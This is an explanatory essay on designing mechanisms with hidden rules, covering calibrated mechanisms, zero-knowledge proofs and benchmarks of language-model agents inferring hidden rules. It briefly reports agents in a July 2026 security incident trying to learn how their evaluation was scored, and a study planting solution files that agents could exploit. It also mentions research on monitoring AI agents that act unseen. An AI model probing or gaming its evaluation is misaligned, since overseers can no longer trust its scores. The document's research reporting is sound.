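This gives a method for finding the best mechanism. For every belief about the state, the designer works out how much it could earn if it knew no more than that. It then draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph of these earnings, as Aumann and Maschler did, and discloses enough to move beliefs to points where the curve touches the graph. In the seller's example, let μ be the probability that demand is high. A price of 1/2 earns 1/2 and a price of 1 earns (1 + μ)/3. The better of the two earns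 1/2 up to μ = 1/2, and then rises to 2/3 at μ = 1. The concave curve is a straight line from 1/2 at μ = 0 to 2/3 at μ = 1, with height 7/12 at μ = 1/2. It touches the graph only at the two ends, so the seller should reveal the demand completely.

Partial concealment can pay when the state changes what the agent wants. In another of Doval and Smolin's examples, a seller's good is of kind L or kind R, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. There are three equally common types of buyer:

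| Buyer | Value of L | Value of R | Average value if the chance of R is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |

If the seller always reveals the kind, the best price is 2 in both cases. Two of the three types buy, and the seller earns 1.33 on average. If the seller reveals nothing, A expects a value of 1.5 and the others expect 2, so everyone buys at a price of 1.5 and the seller earns 1.5.

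The seller can do still better by revealing the kind only some of the time. If the good is L, the seller tosses a coin once, at the start, and announces the kind only if it lands heads. If the good is R, the seller says nothing. Silence means that the good is R with probability 2/3, which brings the three buyers' valuations close enough together that all of them will buy at a price of 1.67. The seller is silent three quarters of the time and otherwise charges 2 for L, so average revenue is 1.58.

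A seller who met each buyer only once could earn 1.67 by charging B and C 2 each and charging A 1 for a good that A receives only if it is R. If the seller met the same buyers repeatedly, A would notice having paid for nothing when the good was L and would leave, and B and C would switch to the cheaper offer when it was R. Learning reduces this seller's revenue by only about 5%, compared with 22% in the first example.

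For a single agent whose type is one number, Doval and Smolin show that full disclosure is best even if the state affects how much buyers want the good, as long as the same types want it most in every state. This holds whatever the designer's goal, provided that the mechanism doesn't assign the good by lottery. In the example, the order of types changes with the state, since C wants L more than anyone else does and R less than anyone else does. Even then, concealment helps the designer only in some cases.

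The example also assumes that buyers don't learn from the good itself. Doval and Smolin assume that agents see what they receive and pay, but not how much they benefit, to isolate what the mechanism reveals. A buyer of type A who found the good to be worth 2 would know that it was R. Lasting concealment of this kind is more plausible for something like a warranty that the buyer never has to use.

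### Several agents who see only their own results

When several agents use a mechanism, each can learn its own terms without learning how the rest of the mechanism works. Suppose the authority divides 50 tons among five owners according to their requests and a secret survey of the fish. An owner can learn how their own request affects their quota on average, but not how that effect changes with each set of requests from the others. Doval and Smolin show that the designer may therefore still be able to use information about the state that no agent has learned. Even if the owners shared their average terms, they couldn't reconstruct the full rule. They could learn more from complete monthly records of everyone's requests and quotas, because these would show the quotas that followed each combination of requests.

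Such partial views make secrecy profitable in some settings, but not in ordinary auctions. Doval and Smolin consider a platform that sells an advertising slot and knows how often users would click on each bidder's advertisement. Under standard conditions on the bidders' values and the platform's goals, the platform does as well by publishing the click rates as it would by hiding them from bidders who never learned anything. The platform gains from the data because it can run a better auction, but it doesn't gain from knowing more than the bidders.

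A platform with less standard goals can lose a lot. For example, it may prefer to show small advertisers because users tire of large ones. In an example with a single advertiser of unknown size, the best one-time rule gives the slot to a small advertiser when the click rate is low and to a large one when it is high. If the interaction is repeated, a large advertiser would learn to pretend to be small when the click rate is low. The platform then has to stop favouring small advertisers, and its average payoff falls from 1/4 to 1/8.

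In *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions*, Bergemann and Duetting (2022) give the auctioneer less freedom by fixing a common auction format and letting the auctioneer choose only what each bidder learns about the click rates. The auction must then rank advertisements by the bidder's value per click times a calibrated prediction of the click rate. The auctioneer can make these predictions vague but can't bias them without bidders eventually noticing.

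### From learning to long-run play

The definition of a calibrated mechanism assumes that agents have already learned their terms, and does not model how they experiment. Doval and Smolin's third theorem justifies this simplification for a single agent who uses the same mechanism forever and cares only about its long-run average payoff. The state and any random draw the designer makes at the start, such as the seller's coin toss, stay fixed, while the agent's needs change from round to round. In this repeated game, the designer can bring about exactly the long-run patterns of results produced by two-stage mechanisms that the agent would accept and answer truthfully.

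The agent's beliefs must eventually settle, after which it learns nothing new from outcomes. This requires the mechanism to offer the same terms in every state the agent still considers possible. The agent must also be making the best use of its settled beliefs. Otherwise it could raise its long-run average payoff by playing as before for a long time and then switching to the best response, since the early rounds don't affect that average. It may leave some terms untested, but only if knowing them wouldn't raise the average.

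The fourth theorem shows that letting the terms depend on what has happened so far conceals no more from the agent than a fixed mechanism does. Such terms do give the designer other ways to keep agents honest, because the designer can compare how often an agent makes each report with how often that report should be true.

Suppose the harbour crane is worth $300 to an owner in a busy month and $100 in a quiet one. Half of all months are busy, and the authority wants to lend the crane only in busy months. If it just asks the owner each month, the owner will always claim to be busy. But if it keeps count and accepts the claim in only half of the months, the owner does best by saving the claims for busy months.

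The designer can also permanently exclude anyone who drops out, so an agent will accept a bad month if the arrangement is worthwhile on average. These methods matter most when payments aren't possible. If they are, the authority can charge $200 for the crane, and only a busy owner will pay. Doval and Smolin show that with payments, a fixed mechanism can achieve any assignment of goods that history-dependent rules can.

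Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, studies an AI agent whose goals, abilities and information can change over time, and which may act without the designer seeing. The designer can reward or restrain the agent through future permissions, such as access to tools. Tian finds that better monitoring expands what the designer can achieve, but that it isn't always best for the designer to disclose everything it learns. This theoretical result rests on different assumptions from Doval and Smolin's, so it doesn't contradict their case for transparency.

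### Impatient agents, changing facts and broken promises

No real agent is infinitely patient, and one that leaves early or stops testing too soon may never learn the terms it faces. A designer can earn more from such agents than Doval and Smolin's results suggest. A seller at a holiday resort who meets each buyer only once could use the hidden price of 0 or 3/2 every day, as long as the buyers don't talk to one another. A single online review mentioning the price would be enough to stop this from working. The designer can count on the calibrated mechanism after agents have learned, but the theorems don't establish how long that takes.

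The assumption that the state never changes matters just as much. If demand and the buyer's value were drawn afresh before every meeting, the buyer could learn nothing about the next price from the last one. The seller could then offer the good at a hidden price of 0 or 3/2 each time and earn an average of 3/4 per meeting forever, even from a perfectly patient buyer. Drawing new random numbers every month while the state stays the same only slows a patient agent down, because it still learns the odds under its current terms.

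Doval and Smolin also assume that the designer follows the mechanism, which can be difficult. With the hidden price, a seller who knows demand is low has promised to give the good away, even though a price of 1/2 would always bring a sale. A buyer who sees only the final price can't tell whether the seller has lied about demand.

The designer also learns, which may make it hard to stick even to open prices. Columbia Business School's *How can economic mechanisms remain effective in a world of constant change?* describes how institutions that deal repeatedly with the same people learn about them and are tempted to change the rules. Suppose demand is high, the price is 1, and the buyer's value never changes. A buyer who refuses to pay 1 seems to value the good at 1/2, so the seller is tempted to cut the price to 1/2. A buyer who values the good at 1 can foresee this, refuse once, and pay 1/2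 from then on.

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2022) study designers who can commit to a mechanism for only a short time. They show that a full description of such a mechanism must include both what the agent gets and how much the designer learns. A designer who can't commit to ignoring information may do better by not collecting it.

*Stable Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a test for designers who don't know in advance what agents want. It calls a mechanism stable if the information from running it continues to justify its use. For example, a seller who believes demand is high might charge many buyers a price of 1. If only a third of them buy, the seller would earn more by charging 1/2. The price of 1 is therefore not stable, even though buyers who know it have no reason to change what they do.

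### Proving that a hidden rule is sound

Designers usually make a commitment credible by publishing their mechanism, so that anyone can check whether they have kept to it. But publication can reveal information the designer wants to keep private. For instance, a buyer may be able to calculate a seller's costs from the seller's optimal price. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how a designer can keep its mechanism secret and still prove that it is following a fixed mechanism with certain good properties.

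The traditional solution is to entrust the secret to a third party. Canetti and colleagues recount how the poet Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his works. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that much, and Goethe never learned how much more the publisher might have paid.

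The new method replaces the lawyer with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has three steps:

1. The designer sends an encoded version of the mechanism, which it can't change later, with a proof that the mechanism is incentive compatible and individually rational.
2. The agents send their reports.
3. The designer announces the result, with a proof that it follows from the encoded mechanism and the reports.

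To hide a single price, the seller writes it in binary and encodes each digit separately. Two large numbers, g and h, are public. For each 0, the seller picks a secret random exponent, raises g to that power, and sends the remainder after dividing by a large prime. For each 1, the seller does the same with h. The buyer can't tell the two kinds of result apart, because both look random. The seller can't later claim that a 0 was a 1, because this would require finding a power of g that gives the same remainder as h. There is no known way for an ordinary computer to do this in a reasonable time.

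Suppose the price is 12, or 1100 in binary, and the buyer reports a value of 9. The seller has to prove that the price is at least 10, or 1010 in binary. To do this, the seller can show that wherever 1010 has a 1, the price has a 1 either in the same place or in an earlier place where 1010 has a 0. Both numbers start with a 1. In the third place, 1010 has a 1 and the price has a 0, but the price has a 1 in the second place, where 1010 has a 0. A standard procedure lets the seller prove that at least one of the relevant digits is a 1 without showing which. The buyer learns only that the price is above 9.

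The method works for any mechanism and any property that the designer can state precisely and prove, such as the fairness of a voting rule. A company could use it to show a regulator that a secret rule complies with a law, if the law is precise enough. The method would also expose the seller who makes buyers accept a price of 3/2 before they see it, since no one can prove that a buyer with a value of at most 1 won't lose by paying it.

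Hiding the details may even help people act in their own interest. Canetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov (2018) on a procedure for matching people to places, in which reporting one's preferences honestly is always the best strategy. More participants were honest when the researchers told them only that honesty was best than when they also explained the procedure.

But the method doesn't stop agents from learning from outcomes. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes can reveal a lot about a mechanism, especially when combined with the reports that led to them. They promise only that agents learn no more than they would from a perfectly discreet lawyer. If the seller keeps the price at 12, the buyer can report a higher value each month. Every refusal rules out more prices, and the first sale reveals the price. This needn't reduce the seller's revenue, because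 a buyer who knows the price still does best by buying whenever the good is worth it, but it may reveal the seller's costs.

Canetti and colleagues also describe a contract that pays a worker a fixed share of revenue after costs. The worker sees the revenue and the wage, and can't work out the share or the costs from one payday, but can if the same contract continues. Suppose a skipper earns $1,800 in a month when the catch sells for $10,000, and $2,800 when it sells for $15,000. The extra $5,000 in revenue raised the wage by $1,000, so the share is 20%. A wage of $1,800 is 20% of $9,000, so the costs are $1,000. To keep both figures secret, the boat's owner would have to change at least one of them between paydays.

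## Can language model agents work out hidden rules?

The skipper needed only a little algebra to work out the owner's share and costs from two paydays. Many hidden rules take more effort. An agent has to guess what kind of rule it faces, choose useful tests and remember the results. The argument against secrecy assumes that agents can do this. Until 2026, it was doubtful that language model agents, which act, see what happens and choose again, could do so.

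### Learning without changing the model

A language model's *weights*, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model can still learn from its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers. Its output depends on the whole prompt, so adding the line "13 tons, fine" to a list of past catches changes what it predicts for a catch of 14 tons. This *in-context learning* loosely resembles Bayesian updating. Training gives the model expectations about what rules tend to look like, much as a prior does, and the record in the prompt makes some rules more plausible than others. If someone deletes the record, the model loses what it learned from it.

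In RULEARN, a set of interactive puzzles from 2024, agents often explored inefficiently and struggled to correct wrong guesses. In *Connecting the Dots*, published the same year, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then name the city as Paris. Today's best agents can work out many unfamiliar rules from their prompts, without such training.

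### Why it helps to choose the tests

An agent that chooses its own tests can learn much more from each one than from a fixed example. By halving the range each month, an agent identified one of 1,024 possible catch limits in ten months. An agent reading a list of random catches by other boats with the same limit would need about 2,000 of them to narrow the range as far, because most would be too far from the limit to add any information. Fixed examples can also fail to distinguish between two explanations. If every boat that was fined was large and had landed over 12 tons, an agent can't tell from the list whether size or catch mattered, but it can find out by landing 13 tons from a small boat.

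*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games designed to measure how well players choose what to try. Players must discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Players have limited lives and moves, but many games include a "creative mode" where they can experiment without using up either.

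To check that finding the rules was the hard part, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself. Hiding rules can therefore give a lot of protection against an agent that is bad at discovering them. It gave much less against Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, which won 50 games without being told the rules.

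Language models that are free to experiment don't always run good experiments. Battleday and colleagues cite work by Geng and others in which models tried to reconstruct hidden programs and equations. Running their own tests helped the models only in some cases.

### Twenty games with strange rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve when they play the same game several times. Its 20 text games have rules that often contradict common sense, so that agents can't rely on what they already know. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Agents played five episodes of most games and ten of the five hardest, with three separate attempts at each game.

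The researchers put all scores on a common scale. *Learning gain* is the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three. OpenCode and Claude Code are programming harnesses that let a model keep files and run code.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
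| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

The best humans had higher peak scores than any agent, but the comparison favors the humans. For each game, Li and colleagues picked the top scorer out of 21 to 30 college students after seeing the results, whereas each agent's figure averages its best scores over three attempts. The two leading agents beat even the average of the top five students, so they must be well ahead of a typical student.

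The stronger models used feedback to choose their next test. In one game, the player serves dishes to a king. Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next. In one run, the much weaker GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, however the king reacted. People varied their strategies more than agents did. After a disappointing episode, the top three human players set a personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

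In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions in which nothing changes, to see how much the changes slow learning. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when everything stayed the same and by 2.2 when the surface details changed. For Claude Opus 5, the rate fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. An institution that redesigns its forms without changing the rule behind them might therefore slow weaker agents, but probably won't stop stronger ones.

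### What memory contributes

A model with fixed weights can learn from experience only if that experience is stored outside the weights. Li and colleagues tested this by changing only what information Kimi K3 carried over between episodes. Its learning gain was +0.3 when the harness discarded the record of each episode and +16.9 when the harness added the full history of earlier episodes to the prompt. The same change raised Claude Opus 5's gain from −5.1 to +11.4.

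Several other methods condensed the history into lessons or strategies. With Kimi K3, the full history matched or beat all of them on every measure. With Claude Opus 5, the results were mixed, and some condensed records did slightly better. Condensing can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and the agent's summary then listed many others to avoid, including one that would have worked. Like the boat owner who gave up on 12 tons after one unlucky fine, the agent stopped gathering the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

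Memory also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions. A score of 100% roughly means clearing every level in no more actions than the median person who completed that level. A player who takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for the level. The average human tester scored about 48%, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

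OpenAI noticed that the official test software deleted its model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% at the same level of effort when it also kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

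These results give designers little reason to rely on forgetful agents, because a designer rarely controls what an agent remembers. For example, a lender that removes past decisions from its website can't stop an applicant's agent from keeping a log.

### Writing the rule as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which an agent writes its theory of the rules as a computer program. The agent and the harness repeat four steps:

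1. *Hypothesize.* The agent writes a program that predicts the result of each action.
2. *Certify.* The harness runs the program on every past action and lists the results it gets wrong. The agent uses these errors to revise the program.
3. *Plan.* The agent searches within the program for actions that would reach a goal or test a doubtful point, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. *Act.* The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If a result differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest and returns the surprise to the agent.

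The same method would work on a lake where the limit is 12 tons in most months but 8 tons in every third month, to protect spawning fish. Suppose the authority fines every excess catch, and an agent has this record after six months:

| Month | Catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 tons | No fine |
| 2 | 13 tons | Fine |
| 3 | 12 tons | Fine |
| 4 | 11 tons | No fine |
| 5 | 11 tons | No fine |
| 6 | 11 tons | Fine |

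After two months, the agent writes a program with a limit of 12 tons. It lands 12 tons in the third month and is unexpectedly fined, so it lowers the limit to 11. This fits every result until the sixth month, when the agent is fined again. Lowering the limit to 10 would explain the new fine, but the replay shows that it would wrongly predict fines in months 4 and 5. A program with a lower limit every third month fits all six results. The agent can now land 11 tons in ordinary months and use the ninth month to test a smaller catch.

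On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code. Claude Code also let the model keep notes and run programs, so those abilities alone don't explain Schema's higher score. Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which mattered, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
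|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The agent did worst when it didn't have to stop after a wrong prediction. In one game, it assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at a station it had already used. In another game, without the replay to prevent it, the agent changed its program to fit the current level, and the share of its whole history that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

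A program can also preserve a rule for a long time, so an agent that encounters the rule only occasionally doesn't have to relearn it each time. In MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra with Schema learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them or they reach ordinary ground. It used this rule in a new room about 25,000 actions later, although the harness had condensed the model's working history at least 20 times in between.

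### How quickly the games fell

On DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 with a basic harness. The difference was larger at medium effort, where Schema raised wins from 11 to 19 and cut lives lost from 96 to 34. Losing a life in these games is like being fined on the lake, so an agent using Schema incurs fewer penalties while discovering the rules.

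Battleday and colleagues had reported in August 2026 that the best model won 71% of all 70 games, but only 40% of the hardest 20. For each game, at least one person had won on their first attempt. The newsletter Import AI (2026) guessed that month that AI would match humans on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. AI matched humans on the public games within two months. Much of the improvement came from the newer model, since GPT-6 Astra won 90% of the public games even without Schema. Zeng and colleagues did not test the 49 private games. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on the public and private games, which suggests that the public games are not unusually easy.

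Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.4%. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the perfect score still depended on a test setup with OpenAI's own tools for managing memory.

The leading models now do much of what Schema was designed to make them do. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact, code-like notation for the rules and objects of each game. When it could run code, it built its own simulators and planning programs. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. Making a rule strange should therefore do little to hide it from the best current agents, at least if its effects are clear and immediate.

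### Rules that change without notice

Agents did less well in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks look more like institutional decisions. In settings such as finance and healthcare, the agent sees the details of a case and chooses one of four responses, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which response is best. It might add up several factors, require some or all of several conditions, or check factors in order of priority. Before each batch of cases, the agent can test cases of its own design. Partway through, the rule changes without notice, replacing one factor with another and reversing the effect of a third.

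The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Models that ran more tests didn't always score higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 113 tests per task and scored 52.9, while Gemini averaged 88.

Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by only 6.2 points, while letting agents see the cases they had already decided raised it by 9.4. The software normally hid these cases and showed only how well the agent's choices had turned out. Wang and colleagues interpret the larger gain as a sign that the models are better at reasoning from evidence they are given than at gathering it themselves. It is also another example of how much memory matters.

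The test probably underestimates what the best agents can do, because it didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, and its top scorer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gets only 35% on ARC-AGI-3. But it shows that an agent may keep following an outdated rule after the designer changes it. Gemini scored 64 out of 100 for identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored 48.

### From games to institutional rules

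The people who write these games want players to be able to solve them. ARC Prize cautions that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. Schema's replay relies on this, because it compares a definite prediction with every past result.

Suppose inspectors detect only 5% of catches over the limit. An agent that lands 15 tons every month will be fined only occasionally, so no simple limit fits the whole record. If the agent insists on a perfect match, it may invent a pattern, such as a lower limit in months 7 and 31, that fits past fines but doesn't help predict future ones. It needs a program that predicts probabilities instead. Zeng and colleagues mention earlier systems that write such programs, but when fines are this rare, an agent could wait years for enough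 evidence even with a perfect program.

Games also offer far more trials than most institutions do. On the DiG-bench levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. Someone applying for a mortgage may see one decision in several years, and a refusal can do harm. An online eligibility checker, however, works like the games' creative mode, because an agent can enter invented details and see the answer without penalty. A company whose agents apply on behalf of thousands of customers could also pool the results.

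Institutions often explain their decisions badly, which makes their rules harder to learn. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), small, older models did simulated household tasks and often got only the message "Nothing happened" when they broke an unstated rule, such as trying to hold two objects at once. They tended to repeat failed actions. Chen and colleagues added a second model that reviewed the history every six steps, suggested what the rule might be and proposed a new plan. This raised one model's score on a set of household tasks from 32 to 63 out of 100. Refusals that give no reason can therefore still reveal a rule to an agent that looks for a pattern in them.

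Long, complicated tasks may be harder to learn from than short games. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July, leading models showed little sign of improving over 10 or 30 plays of *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex card-based adventure game. They had the rulebook, so they struggled with finding a good strategy rather than a hidden rule. Newer models have since replaced them, but Epoch AI has kept its analysis of learning across plays internal since September, so there is no public update.

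Institutional rules also apply to many people at once, whereas each of these tests has a single agent learning a rule that doesn't depend on what others do. Suppose the secret limit falls from 12 tons to 10 whenever the whole fleet landed more than 55 tons the month before. An agent that logs only its own catches will find that 11 tons brings a fine in some months and not in others, and it won't see why. To work out the rule, it also needs to know what the other boats landed, and those catches will keep changing as their owners learn too.

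## Do agents act on the rules they infer?

An owner who has worked out that the limit is 12 tons may still land only 10, because they think it wrong to take more or don't connect the discovery to this month's catch. So everyone can learn a hidden rule without anyone changing their behaviour. When owners do act on what they learn, whether the designer loses depends on what the rule rewards. Some of the best evidence about people comes from tax audits, where economists have measured both what taxpayers believe and what they report.

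### What taxpayers learn from an audit

In *Tax compliance after an audit*, Kasper and Rablen (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in Vienna with 273 participants. In each round, participants received an income and chose how much of it to report. They paid 25% tax on what they reported and, if an audit caught them hiding income, 50% on the hidden part. They could also earn money by accurately estimating their chance of an audit.

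The experiment had three versions:

- *Known odds*: 85 people faced a 10% chance of an audit in every round, and the researchers reminded them of it each time.
- *Uncertain odds*: 89 people knew only that the chance was fixed and lay between 5% and 15%. It was actually 11%.
- *Lowest reports*: 99 people knew that each round's audits would go to the 10% who reported the least. Everyone had the same income, but they didn't know how much the others reported, so they had to learn from experience how much was enough to avoid an audit.

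Kasper and Rablen compared how much people changed the share of income they reported in the round after an audit with how much they changed it, on average, from one round to the next.

| Version | Change in share of income reported | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | −13.2 points | Own chance of an audit: −4.3 points |
| Uncertain odds | −2.8 points | Own chance of an audit: −2.2 points |
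| Lowest reports | +19.2 points | Average share that others report: +4.8 points |

When people know that the chance of an audit is 10% in every round, an audit gives them no new information about the next round. After an audit, participants who knew the odds still thought another was less likely. This mistake is called the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that shells never land in the same crater twice. When the odds are uncertain, an audit is slight evidence that they are high. Someone who considers every value from 5% to 15% equally likely should raise their estimate from 10% to 10.8% after one audit. Participants who were uncertain of the odds reported lower estimates instead, but the drop was smaller than among those who knew the odds and too small to distinguish from no change.

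Even a perfect estimate of the chance of an audit wouldn't have given a purely selfish participant a reason to be honest. Hiding 1,000 units of income saves 250 in tax if there is no audit and costs an extra 250 if there is one. At a 10% chance of an audit, hiding the income gains 200 on average, and it stays profitable until the chance reaches 50%. Under the lowest-reports rule, however, people get useful information from an audit, because it means they reported less than almost everyone else.

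This rule rewards people for reporting more than others do, which isn't quite the same as rewarding honesty. A participant who knew the cut-off would do best to report just above it, much as a boat owner who knows the limit lands exactly 12 tons. But the cut-off rises when people report more, so learning tends to push reports up. The harbour authority could do the same by fining whichever boat lands the most each month. Owners who learned what their neighbours usually catch would then have a reason to catch less. The last premise of the argument against secrecy is false here, because the protection doesn't depend on the agents' ignorance.

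The 19-point rise probably overstates how much people learned, because the rule selects people in a round when they have reported unusually little, and many of them would have reported more in the next round anyway. Changes in people's estimates of others' honesty were also only weakly correlated with changes in their own reports. The correlation was 0.1, which could easily be chance.

The 13-point fall is doubtful too. People who already report everything can't report more after an audit, and people who report nothing can't report less after a round without one. When Kasper and Rablen left out these cases, the effect of an audit became +7.3 points with known odds and +13.8 with uncertain odds, while the effect under the lowest-reports rule hardly changed. But leaving out everyone who could only have reported less after an audit also raises the average, so the true effects may lie between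 the original and adjusted estimates.

### Real taxpayers and hidden odds

Studies of real taxpayers mostly find that audits raise reported income or leave it unchanged. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016), in *Do students behave like real taxpayers in the lab?*, describe a Danish experiment by Kleven and others with 42,800 people. In 2007, the tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year, it sent letters to some people in both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half of the people in their group. People who declare their own income complied more after an audit or a threatening letter, and the threat of a certain audit had the stronger effect. Neither audits nor letters affected people whose income someone else reports to the tax office, but these people hardly evaded tax to begin with.

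Some taxpayers do act on what they know about enforcement, but an audit also gives the tax office information. Kasper and Rablen note that a British study attributed the rise in reported income after audits to what the office had learned about people's true incomes. Taxpayers may therefore report more after an audit because the office already knows about more of their income.

Choo and colleagues tested how people report income when they don't know the odds of an audit. They recruited 200 students, 200 employees and 120 self-employed people, who earned money by doing a task and then reported their income. The chance of an audit was 20%, 40% or unknown. Overall, neither doubling the chance nor hiding it changed how much people reported, but higher fines made them report more. Students were the least honest and reacted the most to changes in the rules, including hidden odds.

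In a survey afterwards, most of the self-employed people gave answers suggesting that they had applied their usual standards of honesty in the laboratory. When the researchers removed every mention of tax, audits and fines from the instructions, average compliance fell by half. People who pay tax because they think it is right would be unlikely to exploit the odds of an audit even if they knew them, so hiding the odds from them protects nothing.

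### Answers that agents see but don't use

Language model agents can also ignore useful information, and they usually don't do so out of principle. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs by typing commands; SWE-Bench Verified, where they fix real software bugs; and AppWorld, where they do everyday chores such as managing email. For the first two, the researchers put a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

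They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning with extra training, and gave each model ten attempts at every task.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or ran the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of attempts and used it in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, the planted files raised the model's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9%. It would have succeeded in at least about 80% of attempts if it had used every solution it saw.

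Engländer and colleagues had another model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw a solution in the files. The model found no case in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. Usually the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the prompt instead, so they were able to understand it.

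On some tasks, agents used the solutions they saw more often when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of them at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort, but in AppWorld it used almost none at any level. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them better at fixing bugs but less likely to open the planted file. Engländer and colleagues think that training teaches agents to look for the information they need for their plan and ignore everything else. They tried three kinds of extra training to correct this, but none worked.

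This is compatible with the best agents' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, because an agent can't make progress in those games without working out the rules, whereas the agents in this study had another job to do. An agent filling in a loan application might come across the lender's scoring formula in a web page's code and carry on with the form. It would probably use the formula if its user had asked how to get the best score.

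A designer shouldn't count on agents being so incurious. The study didn't include the strongest models, and its results improved with more reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's inquiry into a July 2026 security incident, found that the agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

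### Beliefs that don't lead to the right action

An agent may learn from the evidence and still choose badly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured beliefs and actions separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed probability. The model knew the payoffs and all past moves but not the opponent's probabilities.

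The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's probabilities from the numbers inside the network just before it chooses. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's own answers.

In about 95% of games, taking the best action according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's choices earned only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probe's estimates would have captured 96% of the rest. A boat owner with the same problem might have a logbook full of evidence that 12 tons is legal and still land 10 tons in many months for no good reason.

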